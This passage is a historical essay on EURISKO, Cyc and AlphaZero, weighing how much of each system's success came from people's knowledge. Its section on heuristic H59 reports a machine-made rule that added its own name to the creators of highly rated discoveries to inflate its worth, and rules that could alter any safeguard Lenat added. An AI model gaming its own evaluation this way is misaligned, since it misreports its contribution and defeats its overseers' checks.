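EURISKO won again in 1982, although the organisers had changed the rules. They banned repairs during battle, for example, which made the agile ship almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which would not have been enough time the first year. But most of the general heuristics were still valid, and the rule about near extremes quickly led to a ship with practically no defence, which filled a key role in the new fleet.

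### How the accounts differ

Descriptions of the winning fleets agree on the main points but differ in some details. Lenat calls the ships that hunted lifeboats "monstrous hulks", but a paragraph later he gives them a moderate size. He says that two opponents in 1981, the second and the last, resigned without firing a shot, while Johnson mentions only one. Lenat ends the paper's account of the game by looking forward to the 1983 tournament, but Johnson quotes him as saying that he stayed away because the organisers threatened to discontinue the event if EURISKO entered and won again. Both statements can be true if the threat came after Lenat submitted the paper in August 1982.

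A later version of the story, made well known by Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 article in the *New Yorker*, conflicts with the paper more seriously. In it, EURISKO's 1981 ships are stationary and lightly armoured, and the program wins again in 1982 because it has found that it can keep much the same strategy by destroying its own ships. In the paper, the 1981 ships are slow but heavily armoured, and the 1982 ships are unarmoured but very fast. The later version seems to have combined the slowness of the first fleet with the weak armour of the second. The paper is more reliable here because Lenat wrote it within weeks of the second tournament, and a Traveller magazine had already published the complete design of the 1981 fleet.

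None of these differences affects the result. Both the paper and Johnson's article rely on Lenat's account of the month before the first tournament, and that reliance matters more than these differences in deciding how much of the fleet to credit to EURISKO.

### What Lenat did each morning

Lenat usually left the program running overnight. In the morning he read the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. In his view, the program had come up with all the innovative designs and design rules and had recognised the importance of most of them. He said that he had recognised the importance of the rest, and had caught errors that EURISKO would have taken a very long time to correct.

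This makes it hard to classify the knowledge that went into the fleet. The 146 concepts and the rules of the game were explicit. Lenat's choices each morning may have been partly tacit, since he gives no rule for deciding which heuristics to reward. He had spent years studying heuristics and may well have recognised a promising one without being able to say why. He was not drawing on a player's experience, because he had never played Traveller or even watched a game.

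The percentages can't be taken as measurements, because Lenat doesn't say how many heuristics he removed or how the run would have gone if he had left them in. There is also some evidence that people could come close to the winning design without EURISKO. The fleet that came second in 1981 also had heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons, though it was less extreme.

### Results in other fields

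Lenat tried EURISKO in eight fields. In mathematics, he replaced AM's 243 rules with 50 more general ones, which he had developed with Simon and the mathematician Woody Bledsoe. EURISKO duplicated many of AM's results. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand further concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, which people later confirmed. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics and seven were useful kinds of slot. One heuristic recommended searching for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. EURISKO had drawn this from cases such as factorization, which takes much longer than multiplication.

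EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians might have left too little to find in such well-explored fields, or that he had represented the mathematics too rigidly. The result is awkward for his explanation that AM failed because it lacked such heuristics, since EURISKO had the means to invent them.

EURISKO's most practical results came from designing three-dimensional microchips. It began by combining pieces of semiconducting material and soon reinvented several standard components, including a common type of transistor. Lenat attributed this to the language he had given the program, in which these components were short expressions. James Gibbons, an electronics expert at Stanford, decided this level of description was too low, and the team switched to describing paths along which current could flow. A rule about symmetry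 then led almost immediately to a small device that performed two logical operations at once. The search took about ten times as many hours as the fleet designs, and only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Some finds were of doubtful use, such as a new memory cell that, according to Johnson, would work most efficiently on a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist.

EURISKO also worked on programs, including its own. When it added an EQ test to the front of EQUAL, EQUAL ran faster, which revealed a small bug in that version of Lisp. But most of the times it swapped EQ and EQUAL in its own code, the change was useless or harmful. It also discovered atoms, the Lisp objects that can't be taken apart, and began overwriting information that Lisp stores with them, which damaged the system it was running on.

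EURISKO played Go using general strategies that Lenat had taken from chess and bridge before he knew the game. It found specialized versions of them for Go but never played very well.

### A heuristic that claimed credit

EURISKO raised a heuristic's worth when the heuristic helped produce something valuable, and each concept had a slot listing its creators. An early machine-made heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a maximum of 1,000. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so useful. When he watched it closely, he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated new conjecture appeared. In Johnson's account, it did this to the highest-rated new concepts.

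H59 had contributed nothing to the discoveries, but the rating procedure used the list of creators and had no way to detect false entries. Such faults were hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could alter any of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually prevented the rules from altering a small part of the program.

Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It was machine-made itself, and EURISKO happened to delete it as one of the first, which ended the problem.

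Lenat had hoped that the program would also improve its control code, which decided what to work on and which rules to run. He had represented this code as concepts so that EURISKO could edit it meaningfully, but reported that this editing "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's inadequate grasp of programming and of theories of learning. EURISKO could therefore improve some of the rules that guided its search, but not the procedure that applied them.

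### The code found in 2023

For forty years, few people outside Lenat's circle could check these reports, because he kept EURISKO's code private. When people asked for it in later decades, he said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame describes finding it in November 2023. Lenat's thesis names the files a user had to load to run AM. White_Flame searched for those names in SAILDART, a public archive of old files from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and found Lenat's directories, which contained AM, EURISKO and files connected with Traveller. A password had protected them until Lenat's death in August 2023.

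White_Flame's first impression was that the code might be complete. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran EURISKO "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat had written it for. The repository for this version has instructions for compiling and starting it.

This refutes the most extreme doubt, that no working program ever existed, but it doesn't confirm the discoveries. Neither White_Flame's account nor the instructions describe a run that reproduced the fleet, the chip designs or the 200 mathematical concepts. The Traveller files are also mixed with other material. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, the same programmer notes that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others, and that an older version might be needed to make the program work. The recovered AM may therefore differ from the one in the thesis.

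A complete copy of EURISKO would not reproduce what Lenat did each morning, but it would allow a useful experiment. Someone could start the program with the original twenty ships, let it run unaided for 1,300 hours and see whether it designed a fleet like the one that won. If it did, Lenat's estimate that the program deserved 40 per cent of the credit would look too low. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the files might be incomplete or the program might have needed him.

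### Applying the four tests

The change of language is the nearest thing to a removal test of EURISKO's representation. Edits that had failed on heuristics written as large blocks of Lisp often succeeded once Lenat divided the same kind of rule among small slots. Similarly, when EURISKO worked on programs, it succeeded only with functions he had coded in slots. This is better evidence that representation matters than anything from AM, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because Lenat changed many other things during those six years.

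The heuristics mattered too. In a simulation of biological evolution, EURISKO learned which changes tended to go together in successful animals, so an offspring could acquire thicker fur, more fat, a whiter coat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports that the animals improved quickly when heuristics guided the changes and almost not at all when the changes were random, but he gives no such comparison for Traveller.

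EURISKO could be applied to more fields than the earlier programs, and its second win showed that some of its rules still worked after the game changed. But according to LessWrong's entry on EURISKO, someone had to describe each field before the program could start. This work helped turn Lenat towards coding common sense. He judged that only Traveller and chip design yielded both valuable concepts and useful heuristics. The program's most general methods, such as generating and testing candidates, seldom produced anything useful and had low ratings. Lenat found it more efficient to add a specific rule for a new situation. This supports the case for specialist knowledge that Feigenbaum had made from DENDRAL, even though Lenat had built EURISKO partly to avoid having people supply that knowledge.

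EURISKO ran out of ideas, at least for Traveller. During one run, it gave the game its own agenda of tasks, which shrank as the program ran out of things to try. After some days, it merged the remaining tasks into its general agenda for games. Lenat reported how AM's hit rate changed over time but not EURISKO's, so it isn't clear whether new heuristics and slots helped EURISKO go longer before running out of ideas. By 1982 the program had produced over 300 heuristics about heuristics, compared with 25 written by people, but this shows only that it could keep writing rules. Few of the rules in Lenat's reports made discoveries in mathematics easier.

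People contributed a large share of EURISKO's results, even apart from Lenat's daily selection. Lenat supplied the 146 concepts, the simulator, the first fleet and the language that made useful changes likely. In chip design, Gibbons chose the level at which the program worked. EURISKO ran thousands of trials and kept designs that experienced players laughed at, and in Traveller that was enough to beat them.

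## Cyc: coding common sense by hand

Lenat first attributed AM's failure to a shortage of heuristics, and then to a language that no longer suited its concepts. After EURISKO he settled on a third explanation, that both programs had started with too little knowledge of the world. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) presented this conclusion in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, where they compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees. They had expected EURISKO to be limited by computing time, and had hoped it would be limited by the need to learn new representations.

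The argument for Cyc is that people learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program that knows little will learn slowly. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) estimated that EURISKO knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old about a billion. He saw two ways to close the gap. Researchers could work out everything that evolution builds into a newborn, put it in a robot and raise the robot for years like a child. Or they could write down what everybody knows and let the program learn the rest by reading and experiment. Lenat chose the second, and in September 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, named after the middle of "encyclopedic", at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The company Cycorp later continued the work.

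His diagnosis is easier to believe for programs that deal with everyday life than for AM, which got stuck on remainders and greatest common divisors. It is hard to see how knowing that water flows downhill would have helped. Lenat's answer was analogy, which Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) illustrate in *CYC* with medicine and war. Suppose a program contains the information that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers, and a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within. If it has no similar rule for medicine, it can propose one. Broad knowledge would then help to generate candidates as well as reject them. But a program also has to recognise useless analogies, such as the paper's example of juries and doughnuts, which both come in twelves.

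### The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis

The Knowledge Principle holds that a system performs a task very well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Lenat and Feigenbaum stressed "specific" because they thought most knowledge loses its power when it is made general enough to apply across fields. They also described three thresholds. A program needs some knowledge to state a problem, more to match an ordinary practitioner, and still more to handle nearly all the rare cases that experts can. Up to the practitioner's level, each added piece of knowledge helps more than the last. They thought 50 to 1,000 if-then rules would be enough to reach this level in many practical tasks, which is why expert systems had been fairly easy to build.

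Their main numerical evidence is DENDRAL's work on the amine with twenty carbon atoms. About 20 of the 25 halvings of the candidate set depended on data from a second instrument, so the example can't show that knowledge supplied most of the program's power.

Under the Breadth Hypothesis, an intelligent system in an unexpected situation must also be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant fields. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general knowledge of electronics and, if that fails, turn the device off and on or hit it. Expert systems had no general knowledge to fall back on, so a program for skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

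They also claimed that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered method of control. They held that strategies for reasoning were simply more knowledge, which a standard procedure could apply. Cyc depended just as much on this claim, because if it were false, a program might contain all of common sense and still be unable to use it.

### Predictions for 1994

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a three-stage plan spanning three decades. They expected the first stage, coding a broad knowledge base by hand, to take about ten years, 200 person-years of work and $50 million. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading, and a decade of reading would give it human-level breadth and depth. When it reached the frontier of human knowledge, it would have to make discoveries through its own research projects.

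These figures depended on the assumption that people know about a million things. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky got 800,000 by supposing that a person stores four new items an hour over the 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21. The agreement between the two is weak evidence, since the number of frames per article and the number of items per hour were both guesses. Estimates based on the brain's neurons and connections were much larger, but Lenat and Feigenbaum thought it unclear what those meant.

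In 1989 Lenat reported half a million entries in Cyc. He expected ten times as many by mid-1990 and about 50 million by the end of 1994, and he thought it would become cheaper around then to let Cyc learn mostly on its own. He joked that the answer to his paper's title, *When Will Machines Learn?*, might be "September 1, 1994". But he had not thought success likely. In *Doug Lenat*, a profile subtitled "a twenty year bet", he says that anyone with a 2 to 10 per cent chance of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it.

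A year after the deadline, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million hand-written assertions and said the project was still moving toward the transition. He had earlier predicted about fifty times as many "entries", but entries and assertions may be different units, so the two counts may not be comparable. Lenat also considered the number unimportant, because one general rule could replace many specific ones. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and it would take around a million rules to state separately that surgeons are rarely masons, doctors are rarely plumbers and so on. Cyc instead used a single rule that two occupations rarely overlap unless one is a kind of the other.

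### Writing down what nobody says

Cyc's staff looked for common sense in what writers leave out. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, by Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". A Cyc employee would note that horses have heads and barns don't, then generalize the first point to "animals have heads". The employee would also add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse.

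This knowledge is tacit only in the weaker sense of Collins's definition. People leave it unstated because nobody needs to hear it, but anyone can state it when asked. Lenat and Marcus concede that a language like English may not be able to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Cyc's builders did not try to give it such skills. They aimed to describe perception and movement only well enough for Cyc to reason about people who see and move.

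They first used frames with slots, as in EURISKO. But a slot records a relation between two things, which is awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" or for one country's beliefs about what another wants. They therefore developed CycL, a language based on formal logic. Lenat and Marcus write the rule that people love their children like this:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

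In words, if a person *x* is a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*. The rule is true only by default. Nearly all of Cyc's rules have exceptions, which people can enter separately.

Each assertion also belongs to one or more contexts. For example, the assertion that people can see each other's noses holds in the context of ordinary daylight but not in that of total darkness. Similarly, Jedi exist in Cyc's *Star Wars* context but not in its real-world context. Assertions in a context share its assumptions, so nobody has to add "in the year 2023" to thousands of statements. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. It also needed rules for deciding when a conclusion from one context holds in another.

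### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could answer an everyday question. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description of the scene says that the girl is walking and has never walked before, but doesn't mention love or happiness. Six rules of common sense supply the connection:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the girl.
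2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, so the girl has accomplished something significant.
3. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows what she has accomplished.
4. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements, would begin by assuming that the person is *not* smiling. It would combine statements two at a time until it derived a contradiction, which would show that the person is smiling. The steps also explain why, and Cyc can print them in stilted but readable English.

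The logic is valid, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the rules. If each of the six rules holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six hold about 74 per cent of the time. Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. Even if each step used a rule that held 99 per cent of the time, all hundred would hold only about 37 per cent of the time.

Cyc mostly avoids such percentages, because its builders would have had to invent them. Instead, it collects arguments for and against each answer and prefers the more specific arguments. Suppose Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so Cyc concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque. This is a sensible way to choose between conflicting arguments, but it doesn't indicate how far to trust a long argument that nothing in the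 knowledge base contradicts.

### Eleven hundred reasoners

Stephen Wolfram, the developer of Mathematica, knew Lenat. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. It was a serious problem, because a theorem prover that can handle statements as complicated as Cyc's is extremely slow, even with far fewer than millions of rules.

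Cyc's builders solved this by storing the same knowledge in several forms and writing a fast, specialised program for each. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover would have to follow a chain of links from city to state to country and onwards, perhaps dozens in all. One specialised program works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Another applies the formula for quadratic equations, and a third balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It used the theorem prover only when all of them failed.

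Lenat then says in a footnote that the theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row that reached it. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years before the paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This is an unusually clear removal test. Cyc's general method of reasoning was a fallback that had contributed nothing for years, and the specialised reasoners produced all of Cyc's answers. DENDRAL's developers, by contrast, had thought that such a fallback might be the most important position on their "big switch". The result also casts doubt on the hope that people could write knowledge down and a standard procedure would apply it. If the 1,100 reasoners count as knowledge too, as Lenat could reply, then people had to supply much more than facts about the world.

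Cyc's builders obtained some of the reasoners much as Buchanan had obtained DENDRAL's rules. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, they showed its chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The builders often turned the experts' explanation into a new reasoner. Cyc may have eased the knowledge acquisition bottleneck for facts, but its builders still had to interview people about shortcuts.

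### Costs and uses

*Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's (2025) obituary for the project, counts 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million over 40 years. This is ten times the labour and, without adjusting for inflation, four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted for the first stage.

Their 1987 paper left open whether hand-coding would speed up as Cyc grew, because people could copy and edit similar entries, or slow down, because related entries would be harder to find. Lenat's 1995 figures come to about 10,000 assertions per person-year, and Liu's to about 15,000, or one every eight minutes of working time. If the two counts are comparable, hand-coding sped up by about half. That is a useful gain, but far less than the accelerating growth Lenat expected once Cyc could learn for itself.

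Cyc found paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Lucid, a new company that offered Cyc's knowledge base to businesses. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to return suitable patients with the reasons for each choice. Lucid was also working with banks and financial firms.

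The hospital project is a partial test of whether Cyc's broad knowledge helps it cope with new fields, as it was supposed to. The project still required new medical knowledge and a new interface. Some extra work is reasonable, since even a well-educated person would have to learn what a pericardial window is. To show that common sense had helped, Lucid would have had to compare the effort with that of building the same system without Cyc.

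Lenat and Marcus report no benchmark scores, though public test results could have provided other evidence. They list 16 capabilities that a trustworthy AI needs and explain with examples how Cyc handles some of them. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests this may be because the system is closed.

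In 1995 Lenat discussed the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. He argued that statistics about which words occur together can't settle such questions, but that a program given a few facts about police and demonstrators can settle them easily. Researchers later built a public test, the Winograd schema challenge, from sentences of this kind. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) report that programs now do well on it without any explicit common sense, which they regard as a weakness of the test. The result is also strong evidence against Lenat's claim about statistics, whether or not those programs understand the sentences.

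Machine learning did take over, but without Cyc. Liu notes that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough that never came, and in 2023 people were still checking every assertion by hand before it entered the knowledge base. By then language models were learning from enormous amounts of text without first being given a million coded facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong, at least about reading, when they wrote that learning would not be an effective way to reach the stage at which a program can read.

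### Did Cyc discover anything?

Lenat thought AM and EURISKO stopped making discoveries because they knew too little about the world. The natural test was to give a similar program Cyc's knowledge and see whether it kept making discoveries for longer. Lenat seems never to have done this. The 1987 plan put discovery last, after Cyc had learned to read, and the 2023 paper describes no program of this kind. His explanation therefore remains untested, even though it inspired 2,000 person-years of work.

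Cyc came closest to scientific discovery in a project by Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine. Statistical methods found many correlations between mutations and illnesses in databases of patients' genomes and diseases, but most were noise. Cyc took one correlation at a time and looked for a chain of causes that would explain it. For example, a mutation might lie next to a gene for a protein that speeds up a reaction, which some ten steps later disturbs the normal breakdown of bone and causes early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check for in the patients' records.

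Lenat and Marcus say that this was exponentially faster than asking Cyc to propose causal chains without guidance. An example shows why it might be. If each step has ten possible continuations, ten billion ten-step chains lead from a mutation. A program that also knows the disease could work five steps forwards from the mutation and five steps backwards from the disease, leaving only 200,000 partial chains to compare. The statistics had supplied both the mutation and the disease, so Cyc mainly tested other people's candidates. This is valuable in a discovery system, but it isn't the independent research that Lenat had planned. He and Marcus don't report how many of the explanations proved correct.

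Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc could derive trillions of trillions of new statements in a few steps, such as how many thumbs Lincoln's great-grandmother had, so it would never run out of conclusions. Most of these conclusions are true, but almost none are worth knowing, and Cyc's common sense offers little help in picking out the few that are. AM's rules for judging interest were crude, but they were at least meant to do this.

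### The case for trying again

Lenat and Marcus defended Cyc as a partner for language models. They pointed out that the chatbots of early 2023 invented references and could say that Romeo kills himself but not whether he dies. A program like Cyc could check a model's claims and show where every fact in its own argument came from. It could also generate millions of obvious truths for training, such as that cats can breathe, which people seldom write down. In return, language models could draft new assertions for Cyc. GPT-3's translation of a question about touching a blue object into CycL looked impressive at first, but it mistakenly represented the date as having touched the object.

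Later models make fewer of these mistakes. This weakens the examples more than the argument, because an auditable chain of reasons is useful in medicine or tax law even if an unexplained answer is usually right. Cyc can provide such a chain, but the chain shows only which rules Cyc used, so somebody still has to judge whether those rules apply to the case.

Chaudhri and colleagues want to build a new knowledge resource for artificial intelligence. Their proposal came out of a 2025 workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed what kind of resource the field needs and how to build and evaluate it. They accept that other methods have made great progress on many of the uses Lenat planned for Cyc, including information retrieval, translation and speech recognition. But they think that robots still lack everyday knowledge, which engineers have to write from scratch for each project, and that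 checking facts depends too heavily on human experts.

The proposed resource would differ from Cyc in several ways. Cycorp kept most of its knowledge private, and the free version, OpenCyc, contained only a small fraction of it. The new resource would be open, and many groups would contribute modules that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. Contributors could use different formal languages, or even unambiguous English, as long as people could inspect and verify the result. Language models would do much of the drafting, and human experts would review the drafts.

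This could make hand-coding much cheaper, and outsiders could measure what the knowledge contributes if the resource were open. The experts would still need to use their judgement to recognise assertions that are plausible but wrong. The workshop's "overwhelming consensus" that such a resource is needed is weak evidence, because the meeting was about how to create one.

In 1995 Lenat asked how far a user would get with a system simpler than Cyc and without common sense, and said that experience would settle the question. Chaudhri and colleagues think it still hasn't been conclusively settled. They propose to compare systems with and without particular kinds of knowledge on practical tasks, and to examine the reasoning as well as the answers. Lenat could have run the same comparison at any time by switching off Cyc's common sense, as he switched off the theorem prover.

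## AlphaZero: judgement learned by self-play

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, showed that a program that starts with little knowledge can learn board games quickly. Lenat had people write knowledge down because he thought such a program would learn slowly. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned Go partly from human games and partly by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, learned without human games and played better.

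In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. *Learning to Play* (2026) exaggerates slightly when it says the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful heuristics for it, since programs with handwritten rules had reached a strong amateur level. But AlphaGo was the first program to beat a champion, defeating the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

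### How the network guides the search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, whose neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. The network takes in a board position and outputs a preference for each move, expressed as a probability, and a value for the position. The value forecasts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

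The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the program passes the value back to every move on the path. At each branch, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

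Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions found beyond the move, *P* is the network's preference for it, and *N* is the number of simulations that have already tried it. The total counts visits to all the moves at that branch, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and 16 simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves:

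| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The next simulation tries B, which has given better results than A even though the network preferred A. Suppose this simulation reaches a nearly lost position, with a value of −0.9. B's average then drops from 0.30 to 0.10 and its score drops to 0.28, so the following simulation goes back to A.

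The bonus for a move shrinks each time the search visits it, so the network's preferences matter most at the beginning and the results matter more later. A low preference only delays a move, whereas the three-best rule for molecules permanently discards a low-ranked fragment. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, and in serious games it played the move with the most visits.

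### How the search trains the network

The search usually finds stronger moves than the network's preferences alone, so the program can use the search results to train the network. Suppose B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the network's preference for B from 0.3 towards 0.75. When the game is over, training also moves the values of its positions towards the actual result. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the program minimises

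(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where *z* is the result, *v* the network's forecast, *π* the share of visits each move received and *p* the network's preference for it. The first term grows as the forecast gets worse, and the second as the preferences depart from the search.

A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search provides better training data. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and at first played almost randomly. But the rules give every finished game a winner, so the program could learn from even its first games.

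### Removing the human games

The AlphaGo programs amount to a removal test of human knowledge. Silver and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale, on which a player who is 200 points ahead should win about 75 per cent of games:

| Program | Source of its knowledge | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games, handwritten features, self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games, handwritten features, self-play | 3,739 |
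| AlphaGo Master | human games, handwritten features, self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | self-play only | 3,055 |

After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes an article in which the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result as a sign that reinforcement learning, or learning from the results of one's own actions, can do much better than relying on human expertise. Richard Sutton later generalized from such cases, arguing that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

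However, the 100–0 match isn't a clean removal test, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and combining the preferences and values in a single network added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the handwritten features. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 per cent expected from their ratings.

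Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design solely to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Human games therefore gave a head start that self-play soon made unnecessary. They may also have held AlphaGo Master back a little, but the only evidence for this is a comparison of two programs.

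Removing the search did far more damage than removing the human games. The network on its own was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, even though it never looked ahead. But it was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the full program, so it would be expected to win only about one game in 200,000 against it. The network had also learned from search results during training, so this comparison, which removes search only during play, underestimates how much search contributed.

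AlphaZero used the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with almost no changes between games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each game and tested it in 100-game matches against other programs. AlphaZero won 90 games against the shogi program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, and it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. Against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, according to *truth from zero* (2017).

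Stockfish evaluated positions using features that people had written and tuned. It examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000, so AlphaZero searched far more selectively. AlphaZero may still have done at least as much computing, because its network takes much longer to evaluate a position than Stockfish's formula does. The match may also have put Stockfish at a disadvantage, because it had one gigabyte of memory for storing results, less than a byte for each of the 4.2 billion positions it could examine in the minute allowed per move.

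### What people still supplied

AlphaZero's developers list the knowledge they gave it. They gave the program the rules, which it used to work out legal moves, simulate continuations and score finished games. The network received the board as a grid, so it didn't have to learn which squares are next to each other. The chess version encoded moves by direction and distance, with separate codes for knight moves. The developers also set a maximum length for games and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing.

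This is much less than Lenat gave EURISKO, but the list leaves out the search method, the learning method and the design of the network. The two changes to the network's design raised the program's rating by about 1,200 points, nearly four times the gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. People had developed this type of network for recognising images, so it contained little that was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a program can do without human knowledge of Go, but it still depended heavily on human knowledge of how to build learning machines.

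It also needed far more practice than a person could get. The version that beat AlphaGo Master played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

### Chess concepts inside the network

AlphaZero's judgement is tacit at least in the weaker sense of Collins's definition, since nobody has set it out in words. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but the weights don't help a chess player understand why the program chooses a move. It is harder to say whether someone *could* put that judgement into words.

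McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players already use, such as king safety and the threat of checkmate. For each concept, they ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the numbers computed inside it. They then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers, called a linear probe, to predict the concept, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. If the probe predicts the concept well, information about the concept is easy to extract from the network.

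The probes found many human concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Most of these concepts were hard to extract from the raw board or from a network with random weights, so the probes were detecting something the network had learned. Many appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps. But as AlphaZero became very strong, its later layers matched Stockfish's measure of material (the worth of each side's pieces) less closely. The network may have learned a different way of judging material, one that players have no name for.

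The probes show only a correlation, so AlphaZero may not use all of these concepts to choose its moves. Researchers also have to define a concept before they can probe for it, so this method can't discover concepts that people don't already have.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that were new to people. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines that its search had rejected, and used the comparison to look for candidate concepts. Each candidate was a direction in the network's internal numbers along which the chosen line scored at least as high as the rejected lines at every step, using as few of the numbers as possible.

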